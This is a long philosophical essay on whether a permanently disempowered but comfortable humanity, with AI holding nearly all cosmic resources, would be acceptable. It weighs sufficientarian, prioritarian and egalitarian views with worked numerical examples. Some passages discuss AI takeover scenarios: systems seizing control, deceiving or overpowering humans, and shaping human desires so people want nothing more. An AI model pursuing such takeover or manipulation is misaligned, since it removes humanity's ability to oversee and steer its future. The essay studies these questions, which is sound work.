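# Is a Guaranteed Good Life Enough if AI Controls Nearly All Future Resources?

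## A future in which humans live well and AI holds nearly everything

Permanent disempowerment is a possible outcome of the development of artificial intelligence (AI) in which humanity survives, possibly in comfort, but never controls more than a tiny share of resources. Writers on the long-term future measure that share against the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Much of the discussion of extreme risks from AI concerns human extinction. Permanent disempowerment raises a different concern because AI systems would decide how almost all of these resources are used, even if nobody suffered or died early.

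Three views from moral philosophy bear on whether such a future would be acceptable. Sufficientarianism is the view that the most important thing in distribution is for everyone to have enough, rather than equal amounts. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Relational egalitarianism is the view that equality is more about people relating as equals, without hierarchy or domination, than about equal holdings. Domination here means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, even if that power is never used.

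### The four stipulations

In this scenario, humans live well for as long as they exist, and they have a guarantee that this will continue. However, almost all the resources that civilisation can reach are permanently outside their control.

Living well means having a life that is good according to whichever account of welfare is correct. The condition applies to everyone, so a high average with a miserable minority would fail it. It covers the people alive when AI systems take control as well as their descendants, whereas some descriptions of a surviving humanity do not protect the present generation.

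The guarantee rules out the risk that humans will later lose their good lives. A world in which AI systems treat humans well for a century but might stop in the next is a different and worse case. Assuming the guarantee for the sake of argument doesn't explain who could enforce it, or what it is worth to people who can't enforce it.

This arrangement differs from guardianship because it is permanent. A child whose trustees run her estate until she is twenty-one then takes control of it, but in this future no later generation of humans can renegotiate the division of resources or earn a larger share.

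"Almost all" means something like 99.99%. If AI systems held two thirds of the endowment and humans held the rest, some of the same worries would arise, but humans would still be a major power.

### Welfare, ownership, control and authority

Welfare is how well someone's life goes. Ownership is legal title, control is the ability to decide what happens to a thing, and political authority is the standing to make rules that bind others. People often have all four, but they can have some without the others. An heir may own an estate that trustees control, and a prosperous foreigner may live very well in a country where she cannot vote. The humans in this case live well. They might even hold legal title to distant galaxies through inherited shares, and the case would be the same as long as AI systems decided what to do with those galaxies. They might also govern their own towns, or all of Earth,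 but have no say in what happens elsewhere.

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, also distinguishes "power over" from "power to". One party has power over another to the extent that it can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. This need not be objectionable. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who directs the players with their consent and for their good. Bales calls power over someone "domination" when it is illegitimate. Power to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life.

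Gaining power over people takes power away from them, but gaining power to do things need not. Anyone who acquires illegitimate power over another person disempowers that person. A researcher who cures cancer gains power to do things through the wealth the cure brings, and the patients gain it too through better health. So AI systems could acquire an enormous capacity to act without humans losing any of theirs. Whether humans would lose some depends on how the systems acquired that capacity and what they did with it.

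Bales then distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment: domination, incapacitation (losing the power to make a desirable day-to-day life) and disenfranchisement (humanity losing influence over the decisions that shape civilisation). This scenario includes disenfranchisement by definition, while the stipulation that humans live well largely rules out incapacitation. Domination is hard to rule out, because AI systems with vast wealth, advanced technology and political power could plausibly control humans if they chose to, even if they never did.

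Bales also describes a similar scenario, in which humans keep most of Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way and take its resources. He counts this as disenfranchisement but hesitates to call it disempowerment, because humanity could still make a flourishing society in its own corner. He thinks the choice of word is hard to separate from a judgement about whether the arrangement is acceptable. He suggests judging it twice, once before the AI systems exist and once after, because a division that would be just among existing beings may still be one that nobody should bring about. He would also ask whether the AI civilisation is itself morally desirable, and whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it requires vast resources to go to moral ends whenever they can. The last question matters most here, because if morality is insatiable, the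 comfort of a few billion humans is only a small part of what determines whether the arrangement is acceptable.

Disenfranchisement is a loss to humanity as a whole, but what any one person loses is less obvious. According to *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), almost all individuals are in effect already disenfranchised, and a transfer of control to AI might make little practical difference to most of them. That fairly describes one person's influence. But people can now act together, and electorates, unions and revolutions have changed things that no single member could have. Permanent exclusion would end this collective influence too.

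### Nesov's account of permanent disempowerment

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the online forum LessWrong, has discussed the term "permanent disempowerment" most fully. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he argues that permanent disempowerment is the likely result if companies soon build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI capable of unbounded technological development without essential human input.

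Nesov's argument starts from what would be scarce for a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. Once technology is mature, ordinary goods and services no longer usefully measure wealth. The lasting constraints are the amount of matter, the speed of light and the accelerating expansion of the universe. A superintelligence could easily provide an excellent human life, because doing so takes little matter and the technology would already exist. But whoever gives away a galaxy always has to go without it. Nesov therefore expects AI systems to be generous about humans' quality of life but to share few of their resources.

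AI systems would need some regard for humans to be generous at all, and Nesov thinks a slight amount would be enough. They might acquire it by learning from human writing, or because developers partly succeed in giving them good values. They might then treat humans as humans would probably treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, not letting it die out or treating it badly if sparing it took trivial resources and was completely safe. Nesov adds that farm animals suffer as a by-product of extracting value from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or anything else it could extract from humans.

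An AI without that regard would not spare humanity just because doing so takes few resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same share of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light, and Arnault does not give away $77 for purposes that don't interest him. Nesov agrees that his own argument fails without minimally friendly AI, so the two disagree about how likely such AI is. Replying to a reader, Nesov put the chance of extinction at 20%, the chance that humanity captures a significant part of the cosmic endowment at perhaps 2%, and the chance of a future warped against human wishes at perhaps 1%. That leaves a little over three quarters for permanent disempowerment. These are one writer's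 estimates and are not derived from a model.

Nesov's outcome covers somewhat more than the case discussed here. He uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds and developments that originate in present civilisation, which may eventually include no biological humans. He concedes that a stingy superintelligence could kill everyone now alive and later reconstruct humanity from genetic data and cultural records, and the future of humanity would still have survived by his definition. The case here excludes this because it requires that humans live well. He also allows that humans might lack direct access to the physical world, to keep them from doing harm there. Whether they could live well that way depends on how much contact with reality a good life needs.

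A small share would also eventually limit human lives, however well AI systems managed it. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so no human could grow to match the strongest AI systems. Long after the stars have burned out, the size of the share would determine how long individuals and societies could last, so a good life "for as long as they exist" would be shorter with a small share than with a large one.

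Nesov does not think people would stop running their own lives. In *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* (2025), he points out that the laws of physics govern every movement of a person's body, yet the person's decisions are still their own. Likewise, a superintelligence could predict or carry out someone's choices and they would still be that person's choices, as long as it did not turn the person into someone else. One reader objected that people would defer to the AI and gradually lose the ability to decide for themselves. That is a serious worry about the quality of human lives, but it concerns personal agency, whereas the case as stipulated removes humanity's part in deciding what happens to the wider universe.

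### Three ways of dividing the endowment

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three policies that specify what share of resources goes to humans and what share to AI systems. The AI systems in their example are super-beneficiaries, meaning beings far more efficient than a human at turning resources into welfare.

| Allocation | Share to humans | Share to super-beneficiaries |
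|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | none |
| B | none | 100% |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, likes B best. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is about 99.99% as good by that standard. This follows if welfare grows in proportion to the resources that super-beneficiaries receive, because taking away 0.01% of the resources then reduces welfare by about 0.01%.

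A is best from what they call an ordinary human perspective, but they write that C "may also be 90+% as desirable" because digital minds would make possible wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's total, so even 0.01% would be a fortune. This is a plausible reason for a high number, but they don't derive the 90%, so the figure is a judgement about how much humans would value having the other 99.99%.

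Based on the two estimates, Shulman and Bostrom favour making C more likely and both A and B less likely. C scores well by either standard, so it hedges against one of them being mistaken. C has the same quantities as the present case but includes no guarantee. They think the harder problem is finding an arrangement that reliably stops either party from trampling the other later.

### How large a tiny share can be

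Nesov says about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, a figure he takes from Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how far self-replicating probes could travel from the Sun as the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of range. The distance depends heavily on the probes' launch speed.

| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Galaxies within reach | 0.01% of them |
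|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.13 billion | 413,000 |
| 80% | 762 million | 76,200 |
| 50% | 116 million | 11,600 |

By Nesov's round figure, humans would receive 400,000 galaxies under allocation C, or one for every 20,000 people in a population of eight billion.

At the other extreme, humans might keep only Earth, which intercepts roughly 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky notes that even this is far more than bare survival requires. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would power every living person.

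Earth and 400,000 galaxies are both tiny shares of all future resources, but if each galaxy contains a hundred billion stars like the Sun, the galaxies provide around 10²⁶ times as much energy as the sunlight reaching Earth. People confined to that sunlight would soon have to limit their numbers and the scale of their projects, whereas people with 400,000 galaxies would face no such limit for a very long time, and any complaint they had would be about their standing or what was happening in the rest of the universe.

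The same magnitudes allow a rough check on the "90+%" estimate. If human welfare rose in direct proportion to resources, C would be worth only 0.01% of A. If welfare stopped rising at some level that C easily exceeds, the two would be equally good. A common assumption in between is that welfare rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Suppose that the population is fixed and that welfare is zero at 800 gigawatts. The starlight of 4 billion galaxies is about 10³⁵ times that level, which makes 35 tenfold steps. Moving from A to C gives up four of them:

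(35 − 4) / 35 ≈ 0.89

Shulman and Bostrom's number is thus close to what a logarithmic curve would give. But the result depends on the curve and the zero point, and people who disagree about the value of C probably often do so because they assume different curves or zero points.

### Variations that change the verdict

The stipulations leave several facts open, and a person could reasonably accept the future on one version of them and reject it on another.

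The value of this future depends partly on whether the AI systems are conscious, even though human lives could be exactly the same either way. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the AI systems in their scenario have welfare. If so, the 99.99% held by AI supports an immense number of good lives, and the human share may even look generous. If the systems feel nothing and have no interests that matter morally, nearly all resources might go to activity that benefits no one.

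It also matters whether a few humans control the AI. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, imagines an economy so rich that a little redistribution lets even the poor live like kings, while a small number of immortal trillionaires hold most of the cosmic endowment forever. *Human empowerment in an AI society* likewise distinguishes some people imposing their will on others from humanity as a whole losing the ability to steer its future. In Alexander's scenario, the majority would have a complaint against other humans with no greater need or higher moral status, and nobody could answer it by arguing that a new kind of mind has a stronger claim to the resources.

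It also matters how the arrangement came about. AI systems might have seized control, in which case they wronged people even if they treated them well afterwards. Control might have passed to them gradually through many small delegations, without anyone intending to surrender it. Or humans might have deliberately handed AI the authority to direct civilisation. Consent counts in favour of such a handover, but only the generation that made it consented, and everyone born later is also excluded from control. Real histories may not fit any of these cases neatly. Jakub Growiec, in *On visions of a good future for humanity* (2026), considers a loss of control that starts out partial and voluntary and then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive.

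## The argument that enough is enough

The most direct defence of this future is that its humans have enough, and that people who have enough cannot complain because others have more. The defence has three premises:

1. Every human has enough and always will.
2. Nobody above the threshold has a complaint about distribution. (The threshold is the level of welfare, resources or capability at which a person counts as having enough.)
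3. No other complaint, whether about humans' standing or about value lost elsewhere in the universe, is strong enough to condemn the outcome.

Therefore the outcome is acceptable.

The scenario stipulates premise 1, though people can disagree about what "enough" includes. Sufficientarianism supplies premise 2. If that premise is true, the gap between 0.01% and 99.99% is not in itself an objection. Premise 3 needs other support, because sufficientarianism is a view about who should get what. It does not settle whether it is acceptable for humans to live under a benevolent ruler, or whether it matters if distant galaxies go to waste. The conclusion is modest, because a defender of the argument can agree that humans would be better off with more.

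### Three claims about having enough

The philosopher Paula Casal introduced the standard terms of this debate in "Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough" (2007). The positive thesis is that we have especially strong reasons to bring people up to the threshold for having enough. The negative thesis is that once everyone is above it, no further distributive principle applies, including equality and priority for the worse off. Liam Shields later proposed a weaker claim, the shift thesis, that reasons to benefit people change in kind or weight at the threshold but do not disappear.

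Premise 2 is the negative thesis. The positive thesis alone cannot support the argument, because someone can think that relieving hunger is urgent and also that inequality among the well fed is unjust. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, lists egalitarians, prioritarians and libertarians who include a sufficiency threshold in their theories. They disagree with sufficientarians about what justice requires above that threshold.

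### Frankfurt on contentment

The modern view began with Harry Frankfurt's "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987). If everyone had enough, Frankfurt wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others". In *Enough Is Too Much*, Knight calls this the doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that providing enough is the only distributive goal.

Frankfurt thought that people who object to the gap between rich and poor are really troubled by how badly the poor live. The gap between the rich and the comfortably off rarely bothers anyone, although it may be larger. He also thought that a preoccupation with equality harms people by leading them to compare their incomes with others' instead of asking what they need for the life they want. Equal shares can also be disastrous. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and only forty units exist, equal division gives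 everyone four units and all ten die, whereas an unequal division can save eight.

By Frankfurt's definition, a person has enough money if she is content to have no more, or if it would be reasonable for her to be content. Her life may still contain grief or boredom, as long as she cannot reasonably blame these on having too little money. Most human troubles in a future run by AI would not come from a lack of resources, since owning another galaxy would not console a widower or mend a friendship.

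Some people would not so easily count as having enough. A person who wants to live for as long as matter and energy allow, or to grow into a mind that can rival the strongest AI systems, could rightly say that humanity's small share stops her. Frankfurt could answer that such ambitions are unreasonable, but he would need an argument about what a good human life is, and contentment alone does not provide one. He was also writing about money, which people mostly want for what it buys. Extending his claim to control over nearly all reachable resources assumes that such control is also only a means.

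### Crisp on compassion

Frankfurt does not clearly explain why comparisons should stop mattering at some level. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) proposes that they stop mattering at the level where people no longer warrant compassion.

Crisp first rejects equality as a goal. An egalitarian must hold that a world where everyone is at welfare level 9 is in some way better than one where half the people are at 99 and half at 100, although nobody is better off in it. Crisp suspects that the ideal of fairness behind equality comes from envy, which sympathy has generalised into anger when anyone does better than anyone else. Vandamme replies in *Why not More Equality?* that a judgement can be correct even if it comes from an inappropriate attitude.

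Crisp then argues against giving priority to the worse off, using a case set in Beverly Hills. Someone can give fine wine to one of two groups. The numbers stand for each person's welfare.

| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| No wine | 80 | 90 |
| Wine for the Rich | 82 | 90 |
| Wine for the Super-rich | 80 | 92 |

Crisp finds it absurd to favour the Rich here for being worse off. Even if the groups were the same size and the benefits identical, he sees no reason to put the Rich first, because he thinks only the amount of welfare matters at that level.

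To explain why priority stops at a threshold, Crisp imagines an impartial spectator who puts herself in the place of everyone affected and cares more about people the worse off they are. He uses "compassion" to mean the special weight she gives to the interests of the badly off. If a very well-off person has a headache, she still wishes him well, but out of ordinary benevolence rather than compassion. Crisp's principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold, and no priority to anyone above it. Among people below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off they are, the more of them it reaches and the larger it is.

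On Crisp's principle, if humans are the Rich and AI systems the Super-rich, humans have no claim to a galaxy merely because the AI systems are better off. But Crisp also finds utilitarianism plausible above the threshold, and on that view each further galaxy should go wherever it produces the most welfare. If the AI systems are super-beneficiaries, the galaxies should go to them, and the result is close to allocation C. If they feel nothing, giving them a galaxy produces no welfare, while humans could have benefited from it, so the arrangement is wrong on the same utilitarian view. Whether the outcome is acceptable therefore still depends on how much welfare, if any, the AI systems get from the galaxies.

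Crisp discusses a similar case. He asks what the spectator would think if she knew that the universe contained trillions of beings whose lives were far better than anyone's on Earth. She might then set the threshold much higher. Crisp finds the question hard, but his intuition is that "eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough" for any being.

His discussion of animals makes that answer less secure. He imagines a contented dog at level 3 and a thousand humans in considerable pain at level 6. With a threshold of 5, his principle gives better biscuits for the dog priority over relieving the humans' pain. Crisp takes this result seriously, but for readers who find it too counterintuitive, he suggests tying compassion to how well a being fares by a standard suited to it. He says he can feel something like compassion for a contented animal, and he considers the idea that its limited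 capacities could warrant that compassion. A superintelligence might feel the same about a contented human. In that case, humans with excellent lives by human standards would fall below the threshold, and Crisp's principle would give them absolute priority over the AI systems.

Knight thinks the Beverly Hills case misleads people. The names make readers think of money, and two groups of very rich people may well be equally happy. They also remind readers of the actual world, where millions are desperately poor, so readers may feel that neither group should get the wine. Knight's cleaner case has only two people, at levels 999 and 1,000, and he believes there is slightly more reason to help the one at 999. The reason is stronger if she is worse off because someone who is now dead racially discriminated against her. Krzesimir Cholewa also re-examines these intuitions in *Sufficient Level and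 Beverly Hills*, where he tries three more detailed versions of the case and ends up proposing two thresholds.

Intuitions about cases like these differ. Yitzhak Benbaji uses a similar case to defend sufficiency but concedes that it is not conclusive. Knight's example of discrimination is more relevant to the future of AI. If AI systems got their share by deceiving or overpowering humans, many people would think humans should get some of it back, however well they lived.

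### Interests that can be met in full

Another argument for premise 2 relies on satiable interests, which can be met so completely that more resources add nothing. Joseph Raz drew attention to principles of this kind in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Hunger is the simplest example. Casal (2024), in *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future*, points out that once a starving stranger has sufficient food, no further nutritional benefit is possible. A principle of making people happier is different because it can never be fully met.

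Sufficientarians usually say that moral reasons to help people are satiable, meaning that the duty to help ends once people have enough. Nielsen (2019), in *Sufficiency and Satiable Values*, says that the values relevant to justice are satiable too, and sets the threshold at the point where they are completely fulfilled. On this view, a person above the threshold can acquire more things but cannot become better off in any way that concerns justice. Nielsen argues that this version avoids two standard objections, that sufficientarians give too much priority to reaching the threshold and that they ignore inequalities above it.

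In Crisp's case, the Rich are worse off than the Super-rich, but he denies that this matters. For Nielsen, a human whose relevant interests are fully met is not worse off in any relevant way than an AI system with ten thousand galaxies. More resources would then stop improving human welfare, as in the earlier case where allocations A and C are equally good for humans.

There is some evidence that people's interests are satiable. Casal reports that above a certain level people with more resources are no more satisfied, and that satisfaction in North America apparently peaked in the 1950s. But those findings concern income and how people rate their lives, and do not show that an interest in living longer, understanding more or having a say in large decisions would ever be fully met. Premise 2 is easy to defend for interests in safety, nourishment and shelter. For the others, a defender must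 show that they are satiable or that they are not matters of justice.

### Counting people and adding up shortfalls

Sufficientarians need some way to compare outcomes in which not everyone has enough. Let *w* be a person's welfare and *T* the threshold. One version counts the people who have enough and tries to make the number as large as possible:

H = number of people with *w* ≥ *T*

Another adds up how far people fall short and tries to make the total as small as possible:

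S = sum, over all people, of max(0, *T* − *w*)

The two can conflict even with three people. Suppose the threshold is 100 and there is time to help either Ana or Ben, but not both.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | People with enough | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 95 | 40 | 120 | 1 | 65 |
| Help Ana | 100 | 40 | 120 | 2 | 60 |
| Help Ben | 95 | 90 | 120 | 1 | 15 |

The headcount favours Ana because she needs only five units to have enough, while the shortfall measure favours Ben, who is far worse off and would gain fifty. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, names Frankfurt and Dale Dorsey among the advocates of headcounts. Critics object that counting heads gets priorities backwards, because a small benefit to someone near the line outweighs a large benefit to someone far below it.

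Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, mathematically characterise rankings by headcount and by shortfall. Their headcount is the proportion of a fixed population that has enough. For shortfalls, they offer a choice between minimising the total (or average) and minimising the largest individual shortfall first. They note that Casal, a critic of sufficiency, and Robert Huseby, a defender, both reject headcounts as a guide to policy.

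In the future considered here, every human has enough, so the proportion of people with enough is 100% and the shortfall is zero. These figures are the same whether humans have 400,000 galaxies or only as much of Earth's sunlight as they need. The two measures would favor different choices only if some people no longer had enough. After a disaster, for example, an AI system that maximized the proportion could abandon the worst-hit people to restore a larger number of slightly injured ones.

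The conclusion that large and small human shares are equally good also depends on a fixed population. If an outcome is better when more individuals have enough, and the population can grow, then a larger human share is better because it can support more people. By the same reasoning, it would be even better to give the resources to AI systems if they have welfare and need fewer resources to reach the threshold.

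### Burdens above the threshold

The negative thesis applies to burdens as well as to luxuries like the wine in Beverly Hills. People who have enough also pay taxes, take risks and clear up after accidents, and Casal objects that the thesis makes it irrelevant how they share these burdens. Under the thesis, a government could raise all its revenue from people with barely more than enough and exempt its billionaires. Shields rejects the thesis partly because, as Vandamme explains, it gives no grounds for condemning policies that take more from the worse off than from the better off when both are above the threshold.

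The result is extreme when the shares are tiny fractions of an enormous endowment. Suppose that humans hold the 400,000 galaxies of allocation C, and that a single star system would give them all enough. AI systems cause an accident that takes 300,000 galaxies to put right, and they take all of these from humanity's share. Humans lose three quarters of what they had, while the AI systems, which hold about 10,000 times as much, lose nothing. No human falls below the threshold, so premise 2 implies that no human has a complaint about the distribution. The same would be true if the AI systems kept doing this until humans had one star system left.

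A defender might reply that this would be theft, and that the complaint is therefore about rights or standing, which belong under premise 3. That reply works if humans already had a secure title to their galaxies. But premise 1 guarantees only a good life, and if humans were entitled to more, then having enough was not the only thing that mattered.

Casal has a similar objection about benefits. She thinks that even when everyone has enough, it is deeply unfair that some people are born with every advantage and contact while others inherit "little more than a name". According to Farrelly's summary in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), she concludes that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

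Distance may weaken these objections. Casal herself finds it strange to worry that the inhabitants of another galaxy might live better than people here, and she mentions this as one reason not to apply equality between distant generations. If AI systems and humans were strangers who had settled separate parts of the universe, the gap between them might matter little. Here, though, they share the same resources, and one of them permanently decides how to divide them.

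Huseby replies by putting the negative thesis at a different level. Hickey (2023) explains in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* that Huseby separates the level that is especially important to reach from a second, possibly much higher level, above which questions of justice do not arise. People below the second level have absolute priority over people above it. This avoids the worst cases of indifference, because someone with barely enough still has a claim against a billionaire.

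It also makes the size of the human share matter. Humans with 400,000 galaxies might all be above Huseby's second level, in which case premise 2 would hold for them. People confined to Earth might be comfortable without reaching that level. If the AI systems were above it, those people would have absolute priority for further resources, and the division would be unjust. Anyone who follows Huseby in defending the three-premise argument must therefore take "enough" in premise 1 to mean his second, higher level.

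Hickey suggests that sufficientarians should also accept an upper limit on what anyone may hold. Sufficiency alone implies only a weak limit. If ten people share thirty units and each is entitled to two, nobody may have more than twelve, because the other nine need eighteen. By the same calculation, AI systems could keep all of the cosmic endowment beyond what humans need for a good life. A stricter limit would require a further principle of fair shares.

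### Where the line falls

Any threshold on a continuous scale looks arbitrary. Casal argues that if the goal is to promote welfare or resources, the scale has no built-in cut-off, and it is hard to see why level 100 should matter in a way that 99 does not. The choice of threshold also creates a trade-off between premises 1 and 2 of the three-premise argument. A low threshold makes premise 1 easy to satisfy but premise 2 hard to believe, because people with food, shelter and little else surely could complain. Raising the threshold makes premise 2 more plausible but premise 1 much harder to satisfy.

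Benbaji denies that vagueness is a problem, because a boundary can be blurred and still leave clear cases on each side, as dusk does between day and night. He also defends a version of sufficientarianism with several thresholds on the same scale, so that less depends on any one of them. Timmer adds that if it is a mistake to treat one range of benefits as categorically more important than another, sufficientarians are not the only ones who make it. John Rawls, for example, gave basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, and equal opportunity absolute priority over the distribution of resources.

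Basili and colleagues propose that a population could choose its threshold collectively. They prove that under some procedures, including simple majority voting with an odd number of voters, nobody gains by misreporting their view. The proof assumes that each voter has a favourite threshold and likes others less the further they are from it. A vote would give the threshold some legitimacy, but a permanent settlement raises the question of who may vote. People born later would have to live with a threshold they had no part in choosing, and AI systems would have an interest in a low one.

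The arbitrariness of the threshold matters less the further humans are above it. If humans had 400,000 galaxies, they would be far above almost any threshold defined by a good human life, so its exact place would make no difference. If they had only Earth's sunlight, population growth could bring them down to the threshold, and a small change in its definition would then determine whether premise 1 was true.

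### What enough may cost everyone else

Casal objects that sufficiency requires too little, and Knight argues that it also requires too much. Knight criticizes the view, held by Crisp and many other sufficientarians, that providing enough has lexical priority, so the smallest gain below the threshold outweighs any gain above it, however large and however many people receive it.

If the threshold is 100, a view that gives lexical priority to reaching it prefers two people at 100 each over one at 200 and the other at 99. It would prefer to raise one person from 99 to 100 even if this took 100 units from each of ten billion people at 200. It also disregards how people came to be below the threshold. In Knight's example, hard-working saints deserve 200 and idle sinners deserve 90. Lexical priority prefers giving the saints 100 and the sinners 200 over giving the saints 200 and the sinners 99.

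Knight's last case has three people and can be adapted to humans and AI. Suppose that the choice is between these two worlds:

| | AI systems | Most humans | One unlucky human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 200 | 200 | 99 |
| Second world | 300 | 100 | 100 |

Lexical priority ranks the second world higher because one person gains a single unit of welfare, even though most humans lose half of theirs and AI systems that already had plenty gain 100 units. A sufficientarian who also wants equality above the threshold cannot object, because the lexical rule decides the case before any second principle applies.

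Crisp could reply that his principle ignores trivial benefits and that one unit is trivial. But Knight points out that an infinitesimal increase in a benefit can then take it from having almost no weight to outweighing everything above the line. Knight recommends weighted sufficientarianism, in which providing enough is very important but other considerations can outweigh it.

The verdict then depends on the weight. In one of Knight's examples, the threshold is 100, and a unit of benefit below it counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. The world with people at 200 and 99 scores 199 × 101 + 100 = 20,199, and the world with both at 100 scores 200 × 101 = 20,200. The weighted view therefore favours the second world, as the lexical view does, but only by one point. With any weight below 100 it would favour the first, so anyone who holds the view has to explain where the weight comes from.

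This objection applies to the promise that humans will *always* have enough, and does not show that humans who have enough have a complaint. If an AI civilisation gave the guarantee lexical priority, it might have to give up any amount of its own welfare to keep a single human from falling just below the threshold. A guarantee with finite weight would be easier to justify to the AI systems, if they have interests that count, but a large enough benefit to them could then override it.

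### Reasons that weaken without vanishing

Shields accepts much of the criticism and gives up the negative thesis. On his view, the reason to benefit someone further weakens as she becomes better off, and the rate at which it weakens changes abruptly at the threshold, like a kink in a graph. This distinguishes his view from that of most prioritarians, who expect a smooth decline. Shields calls this shift the overlooked "grain of truth in sufficientarianism", and argues that the main objections do not apply to it. There can still be more reason to help a person with just over enough than a billionaire, even though both are above the threshold.

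Premise 2 of the three-premise argument then no longer follows. If there are still reasons to benefit people above the threshold, humans with good lives may have a claim to more, and someone has to weigh that claim against whatever supports the AI systems' share.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. On the earlier logarithmic curve, allocation A gives humans about 35 tenfold steps, allocation C gives them about 31, and all of Earth's sunlight would give them about 5.3. We can set the threshold at five steps, which is 10 megawatts per person for eight billion people, and give each step above it some fraction of the moral weight of a step below it. This break is cruder than Shields's kink but easier to compute.

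| Weight of a step above the threshold | C compared with A | Earth's sunlight compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| None (negative thesis) | 100% | 100% |
| One tenth (a version of the shift thesis) | 95% | 63% |
| Full weight (no threshold) | 89% | 15% |

Under the negative thesis, all three shares are equally good for humans. With a weight of one tenth, C loses little, but confining humans to Earth's sunlight loses more than a third of the value, even though everyone still has enough. These figures depend on assumptions such as the weight and the threshold, and they leave out any value in the lives of the AI systems.

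Vandamme concludes that sufficiency with the shift thesis is only a partial view of justice. It needs a second principle for inequalities above the threshold, and Shields does not choose one. Vandamme calls this agnosticism and distinguishes it from Frankfurt's indifference. An agnostic does not claim that inequality among people with enough is just, so cannot use sufficiency to show that a division of the endowment is acceptable.

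Vandamme thinks the second principle could well be equality. He presumes that any distribution should be equal unless there is a good reason for it not to be, such as people's choices, efforts or sacrifices. Sufficientarians tolerate inequalities that have no such justification, so they need to explain why people should stop equalising once everyone has enough. He finds practical reasons for concentrating on deprivation: it is urgent, citizens are more likely to agree about it, and the duty to relieve it gives clear guidance. These are reasons to leave other inequalities aside for now, but they do not show that those inequalities are just.

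In a future where every human permanently has enough, most of the practical reasons for focusing on whether people have enough disappear, because there is no deprivation left to relieve. Vandamme notes that people may assume equality above the threshold will never become a practical question, since providing enough for everyone will take centuries. In this scenario that work is already done, so the question does arise. He also warns that people who gain from the remaining inequality may be biased towards declaring that enough is enough for everyone else. AI developers and AI systems would have reason to check their own judgement for this bias.

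A presumption of equality would not necessarily give humans a large share, however. If each AI system is a separate individual with an equal claim, the human share depends on how many AI systems there are. With eight billion humans and about 80 trillion AI systems, an equal division would leave humans with 0.01% of the total, which is allocation C. With only eight billion AI systems, humans would be entitled to half. If AI systems have no claims of their own, the whole endowment would be divided equally among humans.

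## Whether enough includes power and a share that keeps pace

In the scenario, every human is stipulated to live well. Premise 1 of the three-premise argument is that every human has enough, which is a stronger claim than the stipulation if having enough requires some power as well as a good life.

One way to close the gap is to treat power as part of welfare. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, models an economy in which a person's welfare is

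*W*(*x*, *r*, *s*)

where *x* is what she consumes, *r* is her rights and *s* is the state of the institutions around her. Perrier also argues that satisfying a desire someone else induced in her does not count for as much as satisfying one she formed herself. If so, humans who live well must already have some rights and some protection from manipulation. But *W* is a single number, and a very large *x* could make up for a very small *r*. Humans with magnificent lives and no say in anything might still score higher than anyone alive today. Accounts of the threshold differ over whether to allow this kind of compensation.

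### Contentment

On Frankfurt's account, having enough can include having power and a share that keeps pace, because his threshold is contentment with what one has. *Is Harry Frankfurt's “Doctrine of Sufficiency” Sufficient?* (Chung, 2016) describes this as a non-comparative standard that may differ from person to person. In a future run by AI, a gardener might have enough while her neighbour, who owns the same things but wants to govern, does not.

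AI systems could also produce contentment directly, by raising human children to want nothing beyond the human share. Those children would grow up content, and by Frankfurt's definition they would have enough. Huseby can resist this conclusion because he asks whether contentment is reasonable, and contentment that depends on never having considered an alternative may not be. Davies (2022) describes Huseby's two thresholds as subsistence, where a person's basic needs are met, and full contentment. Neither threshold requires power as such, so humans with good reason to be content could meet both without having power.

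### Freedom from duress

In *Freedom from Duress*, David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen (2015) argue that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, rather than when they are content. Pressure is significant if it would impede any normal person in the same situation. The central areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. People must have the opportunity to succeed in each area, but they may decline to use it.

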